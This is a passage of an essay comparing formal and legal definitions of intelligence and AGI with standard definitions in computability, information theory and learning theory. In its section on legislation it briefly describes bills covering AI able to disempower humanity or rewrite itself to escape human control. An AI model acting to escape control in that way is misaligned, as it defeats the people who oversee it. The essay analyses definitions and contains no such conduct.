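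Research on the theory continues. Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a textbook on AIXI and related agents in 2024, and Legg and Hutter returned to the subject in *From AGI to ASI* in 2026. AIXI is the agent that maximises Υ, so anyone who works on AIXI has to work with Υ or something close to it. This makes Υ a standard definition within this small field. But Hutter, his students and his co-authors wrote much of the work, so it is weaker evidence of uptake than the same amount of independent work would be.

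Legg and Hutter's formula has spread much less widely than their informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Emmert-Streib and colleagues gave both in 2020 but concluded that AI still had no generally accepted definition of intelligence, almost 65 years after the field began. They also quoted another researcher's remark that defining intelligence usually takes "a semester-long struggle" and may not succeed even then.

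A 2015 paper in Nature shows how researchers can adopt the one-sentence definition without the formula. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, the company Legg co-founded, described a program that learned to play 49 Atari games. The paper cited *Universal Intelligence* when it set out the goal of a single algorithm with a wide range of skills. But the team measured success by comparing the program's score in each game with a professional games tester's, and did not weight the scores by complexity.

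Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skill. Beyond citing this definition, researchers and companies have almost exclusively used the benchmark that accompanies it, ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores determine who wins substantial prizes, and OpenAI used one to promote GPT-6 Astra. A company can quote such a score without accepting Chollet's definition.

### What researchers agree on

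Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis carried out the best-known survey on definitions of machine intelligence. For *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they asked people how far they agreed with published definitions of human and machine intelligence, and received more than 500 responses. Among the definitions of machine intelligence, respondents agreed most with the one by the computer scientist Pei Wang, though agreement was far from unanimous.

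Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system's knowledge and resources are insufficient if its computing power is finite, it has to respond in real time, and it may face tasks that nobody anticipated. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a stored table isn't intelligent by this definition, because it already has all the knowledge it needs. AIXI isn't intelligent by this definition either, because it needs unlimited computing power, although it has the highest possible intelligence under another well-known definition, universal intelligence.

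Wang's definition describes the conditions under which an intelligent system works, but it provides no scale for comparing the intelligence of two adaptive systems. It also doesn't specify how much adaptation a system needs to count as intelligent.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang used Carnap's four criteria to defend his definition. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence then invited commentaries from other researchers, including Legg and Chollet, and published them with Wang's reply in 2020. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, preferred John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The exchange did not produce a shared definition, even though most of the contributors had thought about the question for years and were responding to the same text.

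Students of AI mostly learn another approach from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the leading textbook since the 1990s. It sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether they compare a machine with humans or with an ideal of rationality. The Turing test falls under acting humanly. Russell and Norvig prefer to define AI as acting rationally, and compare imitating humans to building aircraft that could fool pigeons.

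Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action that can be expected to do best by some performance measure, given what the agent has perceived and already knows. This resembles Legg and Hutter's framework, except that the designer picks the performance measure for the job. The textbook's first example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Under the stated assumptions this agent is perfectly rational, but nobody would call it very intelligent. The definition is useful for designing an agent for a known purpose, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the intelligence of agents built for different purposes.

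### OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that it concerns something economists already measure, through long records of jobs and wages. OpenAI later built a related benchmark, GDPval (2025), in which experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations.

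The charter doesn't explain how to count "most" work. Whether a system that outperforms people at all computer work but no manual work is AGI may depend on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages, and on whether manual work counts at all. The definition also doesn't specify how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may have. GDPval avoids some of these questions by testing individual desk tasks, but a job involves more than a series of separate tasks.

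For some years, the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, would change if OpenAI reached AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the definition. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is an inadequate test of intelligence, because profits also depend on how many customers a system has and whether its owner charges for it.

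Under the contract as revised in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The companies removed that condition in April 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026).

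The Decoder, citing The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and neither company said it dropped the clause because the definition was too vague. Still, the two companies with the most money at stake on a definition of AGI replaced it with calendar dates. A few months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but no payment between the two companies depended on whether he was right.

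### Definitions with levels and scores

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "Emerging" general system, the lowest of these levels.

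Legg had spent years on Υ, a scale that set no human standard, but he helped to write this paper, whose scale consists almost entirely of comparisons with people. He evidently thought that people tracking the progress of real systems needed something other than Υ, though he took Υ up again in 2026.

The levels specify precisely how well a system must perform, but only vaguely which tasks it must perform. The 2023 paper called for a benchmark with a wide range of cognitive tasks but didn't supply one. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) partly fills this gap by dividing cognition into ten abilities, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and proposing to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on tests of each. Researchers still have to build good tests for several of these abilities, and a different list of abilities could give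 a different profile of the same system.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, goes further and gives an AI a single percentage score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies many modern IQ tests. They chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the score.

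GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but each model's scores varied widely across abilities. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 to 10, and the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories because neither could keep learning from experience after training.

The total score depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 51%. Strength in one ability can also offset weakness in another in the total, although a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs whatever their other scores. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues report both.

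Legg and Hutter objected to giving IQ tests to machines because a program may have only special-purpose tricks for answering the questions. This objection also applies to the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to limit the problem by describing the abilities and giving example tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, but testers who choose different questions may get different scores.

### Task lengths and capability indices

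Several groups now track AI progress with numbers that don't depend on any definition of intelligence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run the model on them, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was useful. Models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, and their scores on the next benchmark can't be compared with those on the last. METR combined three sets of tasks, including 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It could then place GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as Claude 3.7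 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

Many readers took METR's trend as a forecast that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts objects that the study provides little evidence about AGI, and the design of the measure supports this objection. The measure's tasks come mostly from software and related work, and the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Adding up ten thousand receipts would take a person days but a computer only a moment. A longer time horizon shows that a model can do longer tasks of the kinds tested, but it doesn't show how far that ability extends to other kinds.

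A composite capability index combines scores from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI and uses a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles one that psychologists use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

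expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a determines how steeply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one with 150 would score about 73%, and one with 160 about 88%. The index works backwards, by finding the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then get comparable values without having taken the same tests, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

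Epoch set the index's units arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. "Capability" here means whatever makes models do well on the benchmarks Epoch includes. This is close to Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, and it has the same weakness, since nobody can tell from the index whether its benchmarks leave out something important.

Companies still use such indices. Anthropic tracks its models on a version called AECI. The forum discussion *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes the company's calculation that its leading models had gained about 13.6 points a year and that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that trend. At that rate, one point equals roughly four weeks of progress. Anthropic treated the difference as within the margin of error, which was evidence that progress had not accelerated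 with the new model.

By November 2026, METR had used the ECI in a report on Anthropic, estimating that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who judged from the report and Anthropic's published safety policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". An index can therefore inform judgments about a company's safety commitments, and Υ has never been used that way.

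Other measures track the work AI does. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated that its model Claude had been leading 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributing to more than 90% of it. These figures are closer than a puzzle score to what people fear or hope for from AI. But they depend on what counts as leading a piece of work, and a company can raise them by delegating more to the same model.

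Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned about using computing power as a proxy for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the figure that two American states use as a legal threshold.

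### Legal definitions

Laws on AI mostly do not address how intelligent a system is. The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Lawmakers included the word "infers" to exclude ordinary software that only follows rules written by people. A film recommender and a frontier language model both meet the definition, and the rules that apply to each depend on what people use it for.

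The Act comes closer to measuring ability in its rules for general-purpose models. It places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold, so the Act uses computation as a sign of capability rather than a definition of it.

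California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds. A company can check both numbers in its own records without an expert panel having to decide what intelligence is.

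The thresholds provide certainty, but they can miss what lawmakers care about. California's definition of a frontier model includes a failed experiment that used twice the threshold and excludes a model that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. If the state counts operations in the same way as Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold. The revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford to comply, but a small company could also train a dangerous model.

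The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, tries to define capability. It has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass. The bill's temporary pause on development uses a computing threshold and covers systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But the wording of the capability definition matters because the permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and some violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

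Sanders and Casar have described the systems their bill would ban in two ways. Their summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they presented the bill, they described an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A system that only matched people at every task would be superintelligent under the first wording but not the second, so the first would ban what many people call AGI.

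Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, or how to count domains. *Levels of AGI* defines the comparison with percentiles. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the comparison and count ten abilities as the domains. These criteria are debatable, but they are specific enough for a court to know what to look for.

Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs at other tasks. This part matches the sponsors' concern more directly but is harder to test, because nobody can safely run the experiment. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, combines its conditions differently. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, describes superintelligent systems as ones that can run on their own for long stretches, equal or surpass people at most kinds of thinking,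 and possibly rewrite themselves to escape human control. A system that outperformed people at most things but couldn't modify itself would meet the performance test in Sanders and Casar's bill but fall outside the 2025 definition.

Sanders and Casar's bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Schlangen, 2026), a critical article in the magazine Reason, argues that people could dispute whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors themselves had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right,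 the clause bans systems already in use. The article adds that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, although Casar presents it as a main target.

The US executive branch uses almost the same word far more broadly. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". His stated reason, in the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, is that the older term no longer adequately describes today's systems. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the order gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The official term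 therefore covers even email spam filters.

The renaming may spread beyond the government. In November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), though the commission gave no details at the time. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. *What's In A Name* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute.

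## Why did none of the three become standard when other formal definitions did?

AI researchers, companies and lawmakers manage without a shared definition of intelligence. But in computing, communication and learning theory, people turned equally vague ideas into formal definitions that specialists now use by default.

### Computability

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that could decide whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected someone to find such a method. A logician could show that a method exists by presenting one, but proving that none exists required a definition of "method", because the proof had to rule out every possible one.

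Logicians already had an informal idea of a method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. "Ingenuity" was too vague to use in a proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed a replacement based on a system of repeated substitutions. Turing, working independently, proposed one based on a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions look very different, but Turing proved that they cover the same functions. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrei Markov and others turned out to cover the same functions too.

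In 1946, the logician Kurt Gödel said that Turing's concept of computability was the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", because it didn't depend on the choice of formal system. Logicians could define other notions, such as provability, only relative to a particular language.

But agreement between definitions doesn't prove that any of them is right. Georg Kreisel asked what ruled out a systematic error that they all shared. Logicians also knew of a promising definition that had failed. In the 1920s they could still hope that a class called the primitive recursive functions contained every function a person can calculate by rote, until Ackermann described one outside the class.

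Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have changed his mind only when he saw Turing's. Turing analysed what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number at once, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. If the clerk has 50 states and reads one of 10 symbols at a time, a table with 500 rows can list what the clerk does in every case, and a machine can follow that table. Anyone who accepts Turing's description of the clerk therefore has to accept that a machine can do the same calculations.

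Turing used this definition to prove that the method Hilbert and Ackermann sought cannot exist, as Church had done a few months earlier with his own definition. Twelve years later, in 1948, Turing wrote that logicians agreed on the definition.

### Entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out to describe how to reproduce at one place a message that someone has selected at another. He put meaning aside as irrelevant to this engineering problem and measured only how uncertain the receiver is about which message will come. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits per symbol is

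H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

provided that each symbol is independent of the others.

Suppose a source sends A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. Giving every symbol two binary digits wastes some capacity, because writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses exactly 1.75 digits on average. Shannon proved that no code that lets the receiver recover the message can average fewer digits per symbol than the entropy, and that engineers can always get as close to it as they like. A line that carries 7 bits per second can therefore transmit at most four of these symbols per second.

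Shannon also proved that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that satisfies three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. He included this proof mainly to make the definition plausible. "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications," he wrote.

Shannon never settled what "information" means, and nobody has since. He later doubted that a single concept could serve all the applications of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*. Philosophers still dispute how to interpret even the main concepts of his own theory, as Lombardi, Holik and Vanni found in *What is Shannon information?* (2015). Communications engineers nevertheless treat his account as what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the "industry standard", because they needed to know how far they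 could compress a message and entropy gives that limit.

### Learnability

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) followed the example of computability theory, which he noted became possible once people had a precise model of mechanical calculation. He wanted an equally precise model of learning. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and he considered only programs that recognise whether something is an example of a concept.

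Under this definition, a class of concepts, such as all rules of a certain form, is learnable if one algorithm can learn every concept in it from examples, no matter how often each kind of example occurs in nature. For any number h the user picks, there must be a probability of at least 1 − 1/h that the algorithm produces a program that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the true cases. If h is 100, the user can be 99% sure of missing no more than 1% of them. The algorithm must also finish in a feasible time, which may grow as a fixed power of h and of the size of the problem but may not, for instance, double with each added variable. Researchers now call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

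Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S different types. He proved that

2h(S + ln h)

draws are enough to find, with probability above 1 − 1/h, types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten types and h = 100, about 2,920 draws are enough, whatever the proportions of the types and however many marbles the urn holds.

Valiant proved that three classes of logical rules are learnable under suitable conditions. He also gave a reason to expect limits. An attacker can't work out how a secure cipher encrypts, even after seeing many messages alongside their encrypted versions. So a secure cipher that is easy to use is a rule that is easy to apply but impossible to learn in a feasible time.

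The official commentary on Valiant's Turing Award, reprinted in MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*, compares learning theory before 1984 with computability before Turing. It argues that researchers who can do something can demonstrate it, but those who fail need an agreed definition to tell whether the task is impossible or they just haven't found a way to do it. An award citation is bound to be generous, but Church and Turing's work on Hilbert and Ackermann's problem is a good example of this need.

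PAC learning became standard in theory without becoming a practical guide to modern neural networks. A simple version of its guarantee, for a system that fits its training data perfectly, requires about

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where N is the number of different programs the system could end up with, ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2³²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ forms. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the formula asks for more than 220 million examples. Networks of roughly that size come close to this error on a well-known set of photographs after training on only 50,000. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks can also memorise photographs with random labels, so a bound that depends only on what a network could fit can't explain why it does well with the real ones. Theorists have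 since found tighter bounds for some networks, but engineers still mostly judge a network by testing it on data they kept out of training.

### Seven possible explanations

The table shows how well each of seven explanations fits the three proposed definitions of intelligence. The last column lists definitions that became standard even though the same explanation applies to them. An explanation with any entry in that column can't be sufficient by itself.

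| Explanation | Imitation game | Universal intelligence (Υ) | Chollet's formula | Standard definitions it also applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can compute the value | No | Yes | Yes | Kolmogorov complexity |
| A free choice can change the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learnability, in part |
| No theorem links it to rival definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entropy |
| Few people gain a result they need | Yes | Yes | Yes, except through ARC-AGI | None |
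| Developers built systems to pass it | Yes, but late | No | Only ARC-AGI | None |
| The field advanced without it | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three above |
| The author didn't seek a standard | Largely | No | In part | Entropy, in part |

Three definitions that became standard and three that did not are too few to prove a general rule, but they do show that some popular explanations are incomplete.

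### Values that nobody can compute

Uncomputability is a poor explanation for why none of the three became standard. No program can calculate Υ or Chollet's formula exactly, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, but anyone can run the imitation game in an afternoon. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, yet it is standard. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) bases a new measure on it and defends the choice simply by pointing to a long tradition of using it.

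Theorists can work with an uncomputable quantity because they seldom need its value for a particular string. They prove statements about all strings or most long ones. But people who want a measure of intelligence usually want to compare two particular systems, which requires numbers.

Good approximations would help if they agreed with each other. The exact entropy of English is also unknown, but Shannon estimated that about half of ordinary English text is redundant, and he got similar figures from letter statistics, from experiments in which people restored deleted letters, and from results in cryptography. For intelligence, the comparable attempts disagree or don't exist. Legg and Veness's test ranked learning programs sensibly, but a different test based on similar ideas didn't distinguish Q-learning from doctoral students. Uncomputability helps explain why so few people have used these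 definitions to measure intelligence, but not why theorists outside a small group didn't adopt them.

### Choices that bring the disagreement back

Two people who disagree about intelligence can accept any of the three proposals and still disagree, because each leaves a choice open. In the imitation game, they can argue about whether to use expert or ordinary judges, depending on whether they value expertise or social ease. They can also argue about the task values in Chollet's formula or the reference machine in Υ. Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom of the Υ scale.

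Legg and Hutter had seen part of this problem. When discussing cultural bias in human tests, they called the question of how to weight different abilities "fundamental" and said they would have to address it in their own definition. They used Kolmogorov complexity to set the weights because they considered it nearly independent of the choice of reference machine.

The successful definitions also involve choices, but most are harmless. Replacing Turing's machine with Church's substitutions doesn't change which functions are computable. Changing the base of the logarithm in Shannon's formula only changes the unit. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the messages, but people can estimate these by counting, and Shannon proved that estimates from longer and longer blocks of text fall towards a single limit.

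Valiant faced a problem closer to Legg and Hutter's, since a learner's success depends on which examples it meets. He avoided choosing how often each example appears by requiring the learner to succeed whatever the frequencies. Legg and Hutter couldn't have done the same with environments, because for any two different agents, each does better than the other in some environment. Ranking every agent therefore requires deciding how much each environment counts.

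Valiant's definition does leave other choices open, such as whether the learner may ask questions or only see examples, and these can change which classes are learnable. Theorists handle this by stating the conditions in each theorem. A choice that affects the result is a bigger problem for a measure that is supposed to give each system one score.

A 2024 analysis, *Unsocial Intelligence*, goes further. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* summarises it as arguing that no single shared definition of intelligence is available or even desirable, because such definitions contain contested values. The three proposals support the claim that none is available, since each needs a value judgement. But people sometimes agree on weights by convention when they need a common number. For example, statistical offices weight the prices of bread and rent by how much households spend on them,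 and governments adjust pensions by the result, although no theorem proves those weights correct.

### The missing equivalence theorem

The imitation game, Υ and Chollet's formula are not equivalent and can rate the same program differently. Suppose programmers write a separate, perfect strategy for each of a thousand simple games and combine them in one program. The program would earn a lot of reward in those games, which would raise its Υ. It would get no credit for them under Chollet's formula, because its solutions were all built in. It would also fail the imitation game, because it couldn't hold a conversation.

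An equivalence theorem would be harder to prove for intelligence than it was for computability. Church and Turing only had to show that their definitions counted the same functions as computable, whereas two measures of intelligence would have to rank every possible system in the same order.

But entropy became standard without such a theorem. Shannon noticed that physicists already used the same formula in statistical mechanics, but engineers adopted it because of what they could learn from it about codes. Even for computability, equivalence hadn't been enough to convince Gödel, and Turing's analysis of how a human clerk computes did more to persuade him. No one has yet analyzed intelligence in a way that leaves informed critics with so little to object to.

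Valiant now doubts that intelligence will get a standard definition. In the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* (2024), he called notions like smartness and intelligence "almost like nonsense", because people think they know what the words mean but can't define them precisely. He has turned to educability, which he can define. His opinion carries weight because he produced one of the successful definitions, but intelligence may still get a precise definition, as "mechanical method" did after 1930.

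Chen has a different explanation, that existing definitions are too human-centred for comparing people with machines. This is a reasonable criticism of the imitation game and Chollet's formula, but it doesn't explain why Υ didn't become standard, because Legg and Hutter designed Υ to avoid that fault.

### Results that people need

Each successful definition let its users do something they couldn't have done without it. Logicians could prove that a problem has no mechanical solution, engineers could tell when a code was as short as possible, and learning theorists could show that certain kinds of rule can't be learned efficiently.

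The three proposals have produced few theorems that developers can use. The imitation game is a way to judge a machine and has no theory behind it. Gurevich observed that Chollet proved no theorems with his formula. Υ has led to theorems, but most concern AIXI or the measure itself, and a developer can't use them to find out how much data or computing power a system needs to reach a given score.

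Legg and Hutter described a result that would have interested many people. If someone proved an upper limit on Υ for machines that can actually be built, and people scored above it, then people would have to contain some element that no computer can reproduce. They knew of no such limit, and even if someone proved one, somebody would still have to measure Υ in people.

This explanation fits the evidence best, partly because it also accounts for the one exception, ARC-AGI. People use this part of Chollet's proposal, but not his formula, because ARC-AGI gave developers a public target and researchers a sign that models had begun to reason through new puzzles.

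Chen would object that the need for a shared definition is urgent. He writes that many fields want to compare AI systems with one another and with people, and that without such a definition journalists fall back on IQ tests and college entrance exams, which mislead the public. He is right about the demand, but benchmark scores, task lengths and capability indices now meet much of it. Few developers will switch from these measures to a new definition of intelligence just because it is better justified. It also has to be more useful.

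### Systems built to pass the test

People understandably trust a test less once they see how to prepare a machine for it. Researchers and developers have, for example, given chatbots personas for the Turing test and trained models on puzzles like ARC's. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described a chorus of critics saying "that's not thinking" whenever a computer learned to do something new. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because he credits the intelligence to the programmers rather than the program.

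This doesn't explain why no proposal became standard. Hayes and Ford rejected the Turing test as a goal in 1995, long before any machine did well under Turing's three-player rules. The explanation doesn't apply to Υ either, because hardly anyone has tried to build a system to score well on it outside a few experiments. Chollet's formula counts preparation against a system, although the ARC-AGI score doesn't.

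A program designed only to convince a judge for five minutes may be useless for anything else. The successful definitions don't have this weakness. An engineer who designs a code only to get close to the entropy limit produces a good code, because the purpose of the code is to keep messages short.

### A field that advanced anyway

Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI had succeeded only at narrow tasks, perhaps because researchers could say precisely what they wanted only for those tasks. He called the lack of a satisfying answer about intelligence a sign of the field's immaturity, and complained that researchers had largely ignored two long surveys of evaluation methods that Hernández-Orallo published in 2017. Legg and Hutter likewise thought no field could mature as a science without careful work on definition and measurement.

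Later developments counted against this argument. Companies trained language models to predict text and then to please users or solve checkable problems, and the models became able to do a very wide range of work. Nobody had to agree on a definition of intelligence first, because precise goals for each stage of training were enough.

AI researchers could make progress without a formal definition of intelligence, which explains why practitioners felt no urgency about any of the three proposals. But progress without a definition evidently doesn't stop people from adopting a good one later. People had calculated for centuries before Turing defined computability in 1936, engineers had built telephone networks before Shannon defined information in 1948, and machine learning was already a thriving field by the early 1980s, before Valiant defined learnability in 1984.

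### What the authors wanted

Asking why all three proposals failed to become standard assumes an aim that Turing and Chollet didn't fully share. Turing avoided giving a definition when asked for one, and Chollet wrote that he wasn't seeking broad consensus. But Chollet also wanted precise definitions to serve the field as a "North Star", which they could hardly do if few researchers followed them. Legg and Hutter were the most ambitious, since they believed that their equation captured machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense" and wanted it to rest on principles that wouldn't change with technology.

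A modest aim doesn't prevent a definition from becoming standard, however. Shannon confined himself to an engineering problem, and people in many other fields now borrow his measure. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* tries a similar strategy. It argues that its formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a real natural category, and that otherwise the formula still measures a real physical quantity that helps to explain things. This answers the complaint that the paper merely redefines a word, but only if the explanations turn out to be useful. Shannon showed that entropy was useful in the same paper in which he defined it, by proving his coding theorem.

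### The case that the proposals did their jobs

On a more favourable view, each proposal achieved much of what its author wanted. Chollet thinks the imitation game was meant as a device for a philosophical argument, not as a literal test of intelligence. It did very well as an argument, because philosophers have had to answer it ever since. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now do speak that way, although others still contradict them. Against this view, Turing also wanted someone to carry out the experiment, and when machines finally passed, few researchers were persuaded that they were intelligent.

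At the end of their paper, alongside the ambitious claim, Legg and Hutter expressed a modest hope that the debate might at least become more rigorous, since critics had no reason to be less clear and precise than a mathematical definition. They succeeded in that respect. Leike and Hutter proved exactly what is wrong with the definition and under which conditions, which nobody could have done for "the capacity to acquire capacity". But Legg and Hutter also named practical tests as the next major task, and few people took it up after the experiments of 2011.

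Chollet has the strongest claim to have succeeded on his own terms. He wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and thousands of teams have entered competitions on a benchmark he derived from it. But they could enter without using his formula or agreeing with him about intelligence.

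## Does limited uptake show that the concept of intelligence was unclear?

Perhaps no formal definition of intelligence became standard because nobody had a clear concept to formalize. On this argument, if people know what they mean by a word, someone will eventually define it mathematically and others will adopt the definition. The long failure to settle on one would then suggest that people never quite knew what they meant by "intelligence".

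The people who come closest to arguing this way work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then led by Nate Soares, called its work "deconfusion" in its *2018 Update*. Soares explained this as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

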